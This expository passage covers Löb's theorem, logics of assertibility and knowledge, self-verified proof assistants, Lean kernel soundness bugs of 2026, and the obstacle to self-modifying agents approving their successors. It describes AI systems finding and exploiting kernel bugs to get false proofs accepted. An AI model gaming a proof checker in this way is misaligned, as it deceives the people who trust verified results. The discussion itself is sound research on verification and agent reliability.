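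These proofs don't help a designer who doubts PA. If PA had a 10,000-symbol contradiction, PA would still prove that it had none. Chow imagines a sceptic who accepts only some weaker theory and cares only about contradictions short enough to write down. Pudlák and others conjecture that weaker theories have no comparably short proofs that PA is free of short contradictions. If they are right, any proof the sceptic accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she may still think longer ones are worth searching for.

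Pudlák also conjectures that PA has no such short proofs about PA + Con(PA), the theory for which the selector method failed. But Anton Freund and Pakhomov showed in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) that PA does have short proofs about PA plus its "slow consistency", a statement that is weaker than Con(PA) but that PA still cannot prove. PA also has a selector proof that this theory is consistent.

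### Proving that one's theorems are assertible

Weaver changes the logic instead. He starts with a theory S that contains PA and adds a predicate "assertible", meaning roughly that there is a perfect justification for asserting a sentence. The predicate also applies to sentences that contain it. Its main axioms are:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If "if A then B" and A are both assertible, so is B.
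- If "A or B" is assertible, then A is assertible or B is, and conversely.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible, and conversely.

A further axiom states that all the other axioms of the system are assertible.

Weaver leaves out the rule "if A is assertible, then A" because it would lead to a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then L is not assertible, but by the first axiom it is assertible. So L is false. With the omitted rule, we could also infer that L is not assertible, because if it were assertible, it would be true. But that is what L states, so L would be both true and false.

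The law of excluded middle is also a problem, because together with the other axioms it would make 0 = 1 assertible. Weaver therefore uses intuitionistic logic, which lacks this law, for sentences about assertibility. The agent can still use classical logic for ordinary arithmetic.

His first theorem is that the new system proves "every theorem of this system is assertible". The axioms are assertible, and the rules of proof lead from assertible sentences to assertible sentences, so the system can go through any proof by induction on its lines. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible:

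1. For every n, the system proves that n is not the code of a contradiction. This is the argument with two cases again.
2. Whatever the system proves is assertible, so for every n, it is assertible that n is not the code of a contradiction.
3. Therefore "for every n, n is not the code of a contradiction" is assertible.

The system cannot infer that it is consistent from the fact that its consistency is assertible. Weaver lets the agent act on a statement A once it has proved that A is assertible, which resolves all four situations where the original action rule left the agent stuck.

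However, the axioms for "assertible" do not require assertible sentences to be true. Weaver notes that if S has a model, we can extend that model to a model of the new system by counting every sentence as assertible, including 0 = 1. So the theorem that everything the system proves is assertible gives the designer no assurance by itself.

That assurance has to come from Weaver's second theorem: if S is sound, the new system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. His proof builds a list of sentences to count as false, starting with the false sentences of arithmetic. At each later stage, he adds "A is assertible" if A was on the list at the previous stage, and the logical rules determine which compound sentences to add as well. Weaver checks that none of the system's axioms is ever on the list and that the rules of proof never lead from sentences off the list to a sentence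 on it.

Here the designer has to assume that S is sound, because consistency is not enough. If S is PA + ¬Con(PA), the new system proves that it proves 0 = 1. By the first theorem, 0 = 1 is then assertible, and so is every other sentence. The register agent could then write 3 and 5, as it could when a proof of $\Box A$ was enough to permit an action. Weaver's agent can act on more of what it proves, but it needs a stronger assumption than the register agent did before.

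### Weakening the laws of knowledge

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, approaches the problem through epistemic logic, which studies knowledge and belief. Game theorists and computer scientists often describe an ideally rational agent with these laws:

- Distribution: if the agent knows "if A then B" and knows A, it knows B.
- Necessitation: the agent knows every theorem of the logic.
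- Truth: whatever the agent knows is true.
- Positive introspection: if the agent knows A, it knows that it knows A.
- Negative introspection: if the agent does not know A, it knows that it does not.

Distribution, necessitation and positive introspection correspond to the three conditions on the provability box. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, the proof of Löb's theorem applies to its knowledge. The truth axiom is "if the agent knows A, then A" for every sentence A, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence, including 0 = 1. The usual logic of belief fails similarly, because it requires the agent never to believe a contradiction.

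Ahrenbach's solution is to drop the introspection laws for both knowledge and belief. He keeps the other laws and adds a weaker link between knowledge and belief, under which an agent that believes A does not also believe that it doesn't know A. The agent can now know something without knowing that it knows it.

Ahrenbach considers this realistic for people, but it is a poor fit for a machine whose knowledge consists of proofs. Such a machine can check that it has found a proof of A, and positive introspection is a theorem for provability. Adding the Truth law ("whatever the agent knows is true") to the logic also doesn't make the sentences that the program stores as knowledge true, so the designer still needs separate evidence that they are.

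The solution also fails because Truth and necessitation alone produce a contradiction when applied to the sentence D, defined as "the agent does not know D".

1. If the agent knew D, then by Truth D would hold, and so the agent would not know D. Therefore the agent does not know D.
2. This is what D states, so D is a theorem.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows D, which contradicts step 1.

Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. Dropping introspection cannot help, because the derivation doesn't use it. Ahrenbach could exclude sentences like D, but he argues that a logic for humanlike reasoners should include them.

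A logic that keeps self-reference must drop Truth or necessitation. Without necessitation, the agent may fail to know theorems of its own logic. Dropping Truth instead and restoring positive introspection gives a logic in which knowledge behaves like provability in PA. That logic is consistent, but the agent can no longer infer that whatever it knows is true.

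## How do proof checkers check themselves?

Whichever logic the designer chooses, the agent applies it through a proof checker, which is a program and can have bugs. The designer therefore has to trust both that the logic is consistent and that the program implements it correctly. A fault in either could let the register agent write 3 and 5. If the designer is 99% sure of each, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are free of faults is 98.01%, slightly below the 98.04% the agent needs.

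Engineers have worked on both problems for proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. They have verified several proof assistants, sometimes using the assistant itself, and have usually had to add an assumption because of Gödel's theorem.

### The kernel

A proof assistant contains a great deal of code, much of it for finding proofs. To avoid having to trust all of it, the builders put the rules of the logic in a small part called the kernel. HOL Light, for example, is Harrison's proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which covers numbers, functions on numbers, functions on those functions and so on. His *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) describes a kernel of about 400 lines with ten rules of inference. The rest of the program can obtain a theorem only by having the kernel apply these rules. A bug in the search code may cause it to miss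 a proof, but cannot produce a false theorem.

Older versions of HOL had faults of both kinds. The fault in the logic was in its rule for definitions that mention an unspecified type α. For example, a user could define a constant c as "any two things of type α are equal", though the name c doesn't record which type α is. This constant is true if α has only one member and false if α is the type of truth values, so a program that implemented the rule perfectly could still prove a contradiction.

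The faults in the code mostly involved renaming variables. Suppose a function ignores its input x and returns a different variable, also named x, of type α. If we replace α with the input's type, faulty code treats the two variables as one, and the function now returns its input. The rules of HOL forbid this, but the program allowed it.

### Verifying HOL Light in HOL Light

By Gödel's theorem, if HOL is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Harrison instead proved in HOL that the logic is consistent without its axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many "individuals", the basic objects of the logic. He also proved that all of HOL is consistent, but that proof uses an additional axiom.

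HOL without the axiom of infinity has a model with only one individual. The model has two truth values, and every other type consists of functions between types we already have, so every type is finite. Full HOL can construct an infinite set large enough to hold all these types, so it can describe the model and prove the weaker logic consistent.

With the axiom of infinity, the individuals can be the natural numbers, but then the types include the set of all sets of numbers, the set of all sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the last. HOL cannot prove that any set is big enough to hold them all. Harrison's extra axiom states that there is a set larger than the set of natural numbers, and also larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set. ZF proves that such a set exists, so anyone who accepts ZF already accepts the axiom.

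As with Gentzen's proof, the designer cannot be more confident that HOL plus this axiom is consistent than that HOL is. But the verification was mainly meant to find bugs. Harrison notes that almost all implementation bugs in versions of HOL involved renaming and led to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. Trying to prove the weaker logic's implementation correct would therefore have exposed them.

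HOL Light might also have a bug that made it accept an invalid proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought a bug nobody had seen elsewhere was unlikely to appear in this particular proof, and another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, could also check HOL Light's proofs. His verification still left gaps, because he had copied the program's functions into the logic by hand, simplifying some, and had not covered the rules for definitions, where the fault with c had been.

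### Down to machine code

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that it follows the rules of the logic. Instead of assuming Harrison's axiom, they proved that HOL is sound if some structure satisfies certain axioms of set theory. The existence of such a structure can be stated in HOL but not proved there.

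*A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, by Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, says the formalisation was nicknamed Candle. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues used the name for a complete proof assistant modelled on HOL Light. They proved that every theorem its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. A user still has to trust the set-theoretic assumption, the processor, and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the verification.

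### From "provable" to "true"

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a library for HOL4 that lets its users infer A from "HOL proves A". They distinguish the inner HOL, which is the logic they reason about, from the outer HOL, which they reason in. The inference works as follows:

1. Suppose the inner HOL proves A.
2. By the soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues, A is true in every model of the inner HOL.
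3. An extra assumption about the outer HOL, that it has a large enough type, supplies such a model.
4. The library proves that A means the same in this model as in the outer HOL.
5. So A holds in the outer HOL.

Because of Tarski's theorem, no single formula can express truth for every sentence of the outer HOL, so the library produces a new proof of step 4 for each sentence A.

The assumption in step 3 is meant to have the same content as the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, because the sets built before that size would form a model of ZFC. The assumption is therefore much stronger than Harrison's.

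Löb's theorem does not rule this out because the inner HOL lacks this assumption. Like PA+1, the outer HOL justifies trust in a theory weaker than itself, so an agent using it could accept reports from an assistant that reasons in the inner HOL, but not from one as strong as itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announces the work as research on machine reflection. Fallenstein and Kumar also used an infinite series of such cardinals to extend the library for systems that can replace themselves.

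### A checker that gets faster

Milawa, which Jared Davis developed, uses reflection to save time. It starts with a kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp that accepts only very small steps, which make proofs extremely long. A user can write a new checker that accepts larger steps, such as rewriting a whole formula at once, and ask the kernel to switch to it. The kernel first requires a proof of the following:

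$$\text{if the new checker accepts a proof of } A, \text{ then } \Box A.$$

Here $\Box A$ means that A has a proof in the original small steps, which nobody has to write out. Löb's theorem is no obstacle, because the conclusion is $\Box A$, not A. Milawa goes through ten such switches, and the last checker can accept large steps of the kind its users want to take.

Using a new checker because the original logic approves it is safe only if that logic is 1-consistent. The same is true of the action rule that accepts a proof of $\Box A$ in place of a proof of A. If the original logic falsely proved that every sentence has a proof, it would approve a checker that accepts anything.

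Magnus Myreen and Davis proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that both its kernel and the machine code it runs on follow that logic. They needed no extra axiom because Milawa's logic is much weaker than HOL. Their theorem covers everything Milawa prints, so it applies to the later checkers as well as the first.

### Rocq and Lean

In Rocq, called Coq until 2025, a proof is a program and the statement it proves is the program's type. To check a proof, the kernel checks that the program has that type, which can require running parts of the program to see whether two expressions give the same result.

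In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used Rocq to verify a checker for most of Rocq's own logic. They assumed that every computation the logic permits eventually ends, because otherwise the checker might run forever. This assumption also implies that the logic is consistent. A proof of a contradiction would be a program of type "false", and if it ended, it would produce a value of that type, but no such value exists. So by Gödel's theorem, if Rocq's logic is consistent, Rocq cannot prove this assumption about it.

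Lean, a similar system that many mathematicians use, has a series of universes. Each universe is a type that contains the types of the universe before it. This avoids the "type of all types" that made Martin-Löf's first theory inconsistent. Carneiro (2024) wrote *Lean4Lean*, a checker for Lean written in Lean, and began to verify it. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

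*Lean4Lean* cites Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean is consistent if, for every natural number n, ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. A single proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals. Even so, a designer who relies on all of Lean's logic assumes more than one who relies on ZFC.

In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, announced con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof shows that every set of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, and it assumes that this set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. The compiler could still introduce errors, so there is also a version in Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

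The AI system Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close human supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. Harrison's first reply to the worry about circularity is weaker here, because an AI system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts a proof might exploit a bug in the kernel, even one that a person would never have come across. His second reply still applies, since independent kernels can recheck the proof.

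### The bugs so far

Sozeau and colleagues found that Coq had about one critical bug a year. *Lean4Lean* attributes these bugs to complicated interactions between the kernel's many features. By contrast, it says, nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Lean 4's release notes for 10 and 21 August 2026 list fixes for six soundness bugs in the kernel and one in the module system, as well as faults in the software the kernel runs on. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another fault outside the kernel. The table shows some of these cases. Nanoda is an independent Lean kernel written in Rust.

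| What was wrong | Made public in 2026 | AI's part | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check for stray variables in some definitions | 22 July | Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol | Only exploitable by a program running alongside the kernel |
| Missing check of an unused type in some data types | 28 July | An AI system helped write the false proof | An old version of nanoda accepted the proof |
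| Equality test whose answer depended on earlier questions | 21 August | OpenAI's internal models found it | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | OpenAI's internal models wrote an exploit | Nanoda accepted a false proof |
| Memory corruption from an overflowing counter | 21 August | None reported | Nanoda was unaffected |
| Fault in a function that cuts up strings | 9 September | Trail of Bits found it with GPT-5.6 | Outside the kernel |

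The equality bug shows how code can be wrong even when each part seems reasonable. The kernel's test never declares two different expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. It might confirm that a equals b and b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored its positive answers and combined them, so it accepted "a equals c" if it had already confirmed the other two equalities. A carefully written input exploited this dependence on earlier checks to derive a contradiction.

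On 25 July, a public repository appeared with a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem that asks whether repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel dropped one part of a data type's definition without checking it, and the false proof placed an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that made it accept the same expression.

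Using two kernels protects against accidental errors, because two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. But the false proof exploited a different mistake in each kernel, which is much easier to do on purpose than by accident. The person who published it thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI system had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Carneiro's checker didn't protect against the false proof either, because this part of it was copied from the official kernel, including the bug, and he had not yet verified it.

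In 2006, Harrison described a common view that proof assistants do have bugs, but that these are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. That is plausible when people write proofs they understand. The Collatz case is closer to the situation of the agent that searches for proofs of attractive conclusions, because such a search tends to select proofs that the checker wrongly accepts.

De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory, and the release notes likewise describe the other kernel bugs as missing or faulty checks. None of these bugs gives a reason to doubt Lean's logic. The AI systems' searches may even be slight evidence that the logic is consistent, because a contradiction in it would have let them prove anything without exploiting a bug.

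### What people now use kernels for

Mathematicians increasingly rely on kernels to check proofs that nobody has read in full. An OpenAI model's solution to a geometry problem took up 18 pages, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it also had to include a proof of a deep result that nobody had formalised.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with a Lean proof for each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that these proofs declare only Lean's three standard axioms:

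- propext: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Quot.sound: if we group the members of a type by some relation, related members become equal.
- Classical.choice: we can pick a member of any type that has one.

Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, but the list leaves out type universes because they are part of Lean's rules. Carneiro's consistency result needs inaccessible cardinals because of these universes. A proof that uses only Lean's three standard axioms may therefore still depend on assumptions stronger than ZFC.

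In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes OpenAI's warning that manuscripts without Lean proofs might contain errors. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and says that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release.

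On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in it. In the Proofs and Prompts essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls belief in such results "basically an appeal to authority", although he believes them himself.

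What we have to assume about Lean's logic depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim of the form "this never happens", so if Lean proved it, the kernel worked correctly, and Lean's logic is consistent, then the hypothesis is true. To trust a Lean proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, we would need the stronger assumption that the logic is 1-consistent, because the theorem says that a search for a larger pair always succeeds.

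A kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the accompanying Lean proof and found that they were different proofs. Anders Hansen still thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. The Lean proof can therefore support the result without showing that the written argument is correct.

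Several companies want AI systems to prove in Lean that programs are free of bugs, but Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to specify how each program should behave. The register agent depends on its specification too. If the designer typed 15 instead of 12 as the required product, even a perfect kernel would let the agent write 3 and 5.

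## Why is approving a successor harder than acting on one's own theorems?

A successor is an agent that the reasoner builds, or the reasoner itself after a change to its code. To approve a successor, the reasoner must show that the successor's actions will turn out well. It can establish by reading the successor's code that the successor will act only on genuine proofs in the base theory T, but it must also prove that what T proves about those actions is true.

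### The missing step

Suppose the register agent gets a new task every day, each with a different sum and product to match. The agent, $A_1$, has designed a program $A_0$ that follows the same action rule and uses the same theory T, but finds proofs much faster. $A_1$ is deciding whether to build $A_0$ and leave tomorrow's task to it.

Building $A_0$ is an action too, so $A_1$ needs a proof in T that it will turn out well. Since $A_0$ might find no proof tomorrow and do nothing, let us call an action safe if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing, and let the action rule require a proof that the action is safe. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out what $A_1$ would have to prove. For any action a that $A_0$ might take, the argument runs:

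1. If $A_0$ does a, its checker has accepted a proof that a is safe. $A_1$ knows this from reading $A_0$'s program.
2. The checker accepts only genuine T-proofs, so if $A_0$ does a, then T proves that a is safe.
3. If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
4. Therefore, if $A_0$ does a, then a is safe.

If T proved step 4 for all actions at once, $A_1$ could conclude that building $A_0$ is safe. T can prove steps 1 and 2, which are facts about a program. Step 3 is an instance of the reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves that a is safe. To prove step 3 for all actions, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including writing 3 and 5 when the task calls for 2 and 6. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

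The obstacle arises even if $A_0$ is an exact copy of $A_1$ with no flaws, and even if the tasks are easy. For the register tasks, $A_1$ would need only Con(T) and some true axioms about the registers, but a consistent T cannot prove Con(T) either.

### Where the designer's trust was enough

When the register agent writes 2 and 6, it has a proof about those numbers. Only the designer has to infer that the action is safe from the fact that T proves it is safe.

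When $A_1$ builds $A_0$, there is no particular action to prove anything about yet. $A_1$ knows only that for each action $A_0$ takes, $A_0$ will have a proof that the action is safe. To conclude from this that the actions will be safe, $A_1$ has to make the same inference as the designer. The designer can accept that inference without proof, but the action rule requires $A_1$ to prove it in T.

$A_1$ can avoid this problem by keeping $A_0$ as an assistant and checking each of $A_0$'s proofs before anyone acts on it. But $A_1$ then has to keep running and approve every action, and nothing can act faster than $A_1$ can check the proofs.

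$A_1$ can also approve some less capable successors. T proves that an ordinary program for adding and multiplying gives correct answers, so $A_1$ could build a program that tries pairs of numbers and calculates the results. If T is PA, $A_1$ could approve a successor that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, because PA proves reflection for each finite set of its axioms.

A limit on the length of $A_0$'s proofs would help with the register tasks, because PA has fairly short proofs that it contains no short contradictions. But $A_1$ has to choose the limit in advance, and it needs a longer proof to approve a successor with a higher limit.

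Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also required that $A_1$ be able to approve its successor, $A_0$, without knowing what $A_0$ will do, since there is little point in building a better reasoner if you can already predict all its conclusions. They called this the Vingean principle. $A_1$ may prove general facts about $A_0$, such as that its motors move only after its checker has accepted a proof, but it may not rely on simulating $A_0$'s choices.

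### A chain that gets shorter

One repair is to give $A_1$ a stronger theory than its successor. Let $R_0$ be T, and let each $R_{n+1}$ be $R_n$ plus uniform reflection for $R_n$. An agent that uses $R_3$ can prove step 3 for a successor that uses $R_2$. That successor can approve one that uses $R_1$, which can approve one that uses $R_0$. The last agent has no layers of reflection left, so it can't approve even a successor that uses $R_0$.

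Successors also lose theorems. If $R_0$ is PA, then $R_1$ proves Goodstein's theorem and $R_0$ doesn't, so the last agent in the chain can't act on a theorem that its predecessor could use.

Starting with infinitely many layers doesn't solve the problem. Let $R_\omega$ contain the axioms of every $R_n$ with n finite. It proves reflection for each of these theories but not for itself, so an agent that uses it has to give its successor $R_n$ for some finite n, and the chain from there is finite. Larger ordinals only postpone the end of the chain, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

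How much this matters in practice depends on the number of layers. A program that replaces itself a thousand times a second would use up a billion layers in less than twelve days. But a designer can just as easily specify a googolplex layers, which no machine will ever use up. If the designer believes that T's axioms are true of the natural numbers, the extra layers require no doubtful assumptions, since each adds only true sentences if the axioms are true. A designer who just wants a very long chain may find this good enough.

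Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that approve other agents very similar to themselves. In the abstract of their paper, which Yudkowsky posted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they compare the resulting series of agents to a repeating pattern, hence the word "tiling". An agent with n layers can't approve an exact copy of itself, however large n is.

### Defining the problem away

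One could relax what $A_1$ has to prove instead of strengthening the theory. For example, we could call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. The diagonal lemma allows this self-referential definition. $A_1$ could then approve $A_0$, because whatever T proves acceptable is acceptable by definition.

But then T proves "if T proves that a is acceptable, then a is acceptable" for every action a. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable. Writing 3 and 5 is acceptable because T proves that it is, although T has no proof that it is safe.

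### Approval on condition that the theory is consistent

A more natural suggestion is to let $A_1$ assume that its own theory, T, is consistent. T can prove that $A_0$ will get its sums right if T is consistent, though it can't prove this without that assumption. Arguably, this is all anybody can reasonably ask for, since $A_1$ relies on T in everything else it does.

Suppose we change the action rule so that $A_1$ may do b if T proves "if T is consistent, then b is safe". By ordinary logic, T proves this conditional exactly when the theory T + Con(T) proves that b is safe. So the new rule permits the same actions as the original rule would with T + Con(T) as the base theory. We have still added Con(T) as an assumption, but in the rule instead of the theory.

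With the new rule, $A_1$ can approve a successor that follows the original rule with T. That successor can't approve a copy of itself, so the chain ends there. A successor that also follows the new rule in effect acts on theorems of T + Con(T). To approve it, $A_1$ has to know that T + Con(T) is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T + Con(T) can't prove this if it is consistent. We can weaken the rule again to "if T + Con(T) is consistent, then b is safe", but then the successor needs this weaker rule too.

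To stop this, one might write a self-referential rule that lets $A_1$ do b if T proves that b is safe assuming U is consistent, where U is the theory that the rule itself amounts to. Then U is T + Con(U). When T is PA, this is the inconsistent theory BAD. An agent with this rule could approve every successor, but it could also write 3 and 5.

The original conditional, "if T is consistent, then $A_0$ is safe", is still useful to a designer who already believes that T is consistent, because a proof of it is a good reason to switch $A_0$ on. But then the designer is approving the successor, and would have to approve the next one too.

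### Theories that descend forever

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two constructions that let the chain continue without end. In Herreshoff's, the agents' theories differ only in a number. $D_0$ is T plus reflection for $D_1$, $D_1$ is T plus reflection for $D_2$, and so on forever. None of the theories contains reflection for itself, but the agent with $D_0$ can approve a successor with $D_1$, which can approve one with $D_2$.

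In this simple form, the theories are inconsistent. If you take a proof in $D_0$ and raise every index in it by one, you get a proof in $D_1$, because $D_0$'s axioms about $D_1$ become $D_1$'s axioms about $D_2$. $D_0$ can prove this, so it can prove that if a given sentence of arithmetic is provable in $D_0$, it is also provable in $D_1$ and therefore, by $D_0$'s axioms about $D_1$, true. This gives $D_0$ reflection for itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

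The repair puts a guard on each reflection axiom. $D_n$ now contains, for each sentence A:

$$\text{if } n \text{ is not the code of a ZF-proof of } 0=1, \text{ then } (\Box_{D_{n+1}} A \to A).$$

If ZF is consistent, no number codes a ZF proof of a contradiction, and T can prove this for any particular n by calculation. So $D_n$ can always remove the guard from its own axioms and use reflection for $D_{n+1}$. But to show that every proof still works after we raise the indices, $D_0$ would have to prove that all the guards hold, and therefore that ZF is consistent. If T is PA, $D_0$ cannot prove this, so the argument that led to 0 = 1 fails.

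To see that $D_0$ is now consistent, suppose it proved 0 = 1. The axioms of T are true, so one of the guarded axioms would have to be false. Its guard would then hold, and $D_1$ would prove a false sentence. By the same reasoning, $D_1$'s guard would hold and $D_2$ would prove a false sentence, and so on. All the guards would hold, so ZF would be consistent.

This argument needs only PA and a truth predicate for PA, and it shows that if $D_0$ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If $D_0$ were inconsistent, adding the actual contradiction to the argument would give a proof that ZF is consistent. ZF can carry out the whole argument, so it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZF can't do.

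The drawback of the guards is that $D_0$ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The following argument can be carried out in $D_0$. Suppose $D_0$ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, all the guards hold, so the proof still works with its indices raised, and $D_1$ also proves that ZF is inconsistent. By reflection for $D_1$, ZF is then inconsistent. This argument shows in $D_0$ that if $D_0$ proves ZF inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, $D_0$ therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent.

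If ZF is consistent, $D_0$ is not 1-consistent, and an agent that uses it could wait forever for a contradiction in ZF. $D_0$ is still consistent, but to know this the designer has to assume that ZF is consistent, which is a stronger assumption than an agent with PA would otherwise need.

Such agents can also fail through the procrastination paradox. Suppose their goal is that somebody eventually presses a certain button, and each agent can either press it or leave it to a successor. The agent with $D_0$ knows that its successor will act only on a proof in $D_1$ that the button eventually gets pressed, or will press the button if it finds no such proof. By reflection for $D_1$, the button gets pressed either way, so leaving it to the successor achieves the goal. The successor can argue the same way using $D_2$. If every agent prefers to leave the button alone, nobody ever presses it, although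 each agent had a proof that somebody would. This is possible because "somebody eventually presses the button" is a search claim, and a theory that is only consistent can prove such a claim even when it is false.

### Safe for an unknown number of steps

Benja Fallenstein's construction, parametric polymorphism, keeps exactly the same theory for every agent. It adds a constant κ (kappa) to the language of T. κ stands for some natural number, but the axioms don't determine which one. The new theory, $T_\kappa$, has an extra axiom for each sentence A:

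$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and } T_\kappa \text{ proves } A, \text{ then } A \text{ holds with } \kappa - 1 \text{ in place of } \kappa.$$

This is reflection for $T_\kappa$ in $T_\kappa$ itself, except that each use lowers κ by one. The agents' goal also has to mention κ, so they act only if $T_\kappa$ proves that their action keeps things safe for κ steps. In the register example, a step could be a day, and "safe for κ steps" would mean that nobody writes wrong numbers during the next κ days.

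Now suppose $A_1$ wants to build an exact copy of itself that takes over tomorrow. It reasons in $T_\kappa$ as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, today is one of the κ days, and $A_1$ can check today's action itself.
3. The copy will act only if $T_\kappa$ proves that its action is safe for κ days from tomorrow.
4. By the new axiom, its action is safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow.
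5. Together with today, this makes κ days.

So $A_1$ can approve the copy, and the copy can approve another by the same argument. The chain never ends, and no agent's theory is weaker than its predecessor's.

If T is true of the natural numbers, we can prove that $T_\kappa$ is consistent by induction on κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because their condition fails. If all the axioms hold when κ is n, then everything $T_\kappa$ proves is true when κ is n, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1. So all the axioms hold for every value of κ.

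It follows that if $T_\kappa$ proves an action safe for κ days, the action is safe for any number of days. From outside $T_\kappa$, we can see that it is safe forever. Unlike $D_0$, $T_\kappa$ also proves no false sentences of arithmetic, so an agent that uses it won't wait for a contradiction in ZF if none exists.

The agent itself can't prove that κ is greater than 0. It can prove that $T_\kappa$ is consistent if κ is greater than 0, and by Gödel's theorem $T_\kappa$ can't prove its own consistency. If a colleague that also uses $T_\kappa$ reports a proof of some arithmetical sentence A, the agent can conclude only that A holds if κ is greater than 0. As far as the agent can tell, its successors may go wrong after κ steps, but it builds them anyway because its goal covers only the first κ steps.

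The goal also has to divide into steps, as "nobody ever writes wrong numbers" divides into days that each pass or fail. "Somebody eventually presses the button" doesn't divide this way, because a day without a press is not a failure if somebody might press it later. Setting a deadline avoids this procrastination paradox, but the designer has to choose the deadline in advance.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't recommend either construction for a real agent. It is unclear what κ would represent to such an agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe the axioms of $T_\kappa$. They write in the abstract quoted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that they have shown technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but have only partly addressed the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. Both constructions still show that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out endless chains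 of equally strong agents.

### A rule that no successor may change

The designer can avoid the obstacle more simply by not asking $A_1$ to prove that its successor is safe. Suppose the agent has two rules:

- It may take an ordinary action if T proves that the action is safe.
- It may build a successor if T proves that the successor contains these same two rules, with the same theory T.

To use the second rule, $A_1$ needs only the first two steps of the original argument, which are about $A_0$'s program, and not the step that requires reflection. The designer can then argue as before that $A_1$ follows the rules, so its successor does, and so does every later successor. Every ordinary action in the chain then has a T-proof that it is safe. The designer believes that T is sound and so concludes that all these actions are safe.

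The second rule doesn't require much more of T. "This program never acts without an accepted proof" is a claim that something never happens, so a T-proof of it is reliable as long as T is consistent, and the designer has already assumed at least T's consistency.

The drawback is that no successor can change its theory or its rules. If mathematicians found a contradiction in T, the agents would not be allowed to build a successor with a weaker theory, unless T happened to prove that successor safe directly. (An inconsistent T would prove this, but it would also prove every other successor safe.) They also couldn't move to a stronger theory to prove more, or replace proofs with probabilities, even if the designer would welcome the change. The designer has to get T right the first time, or keep the ability to step in and rebuild the agents.

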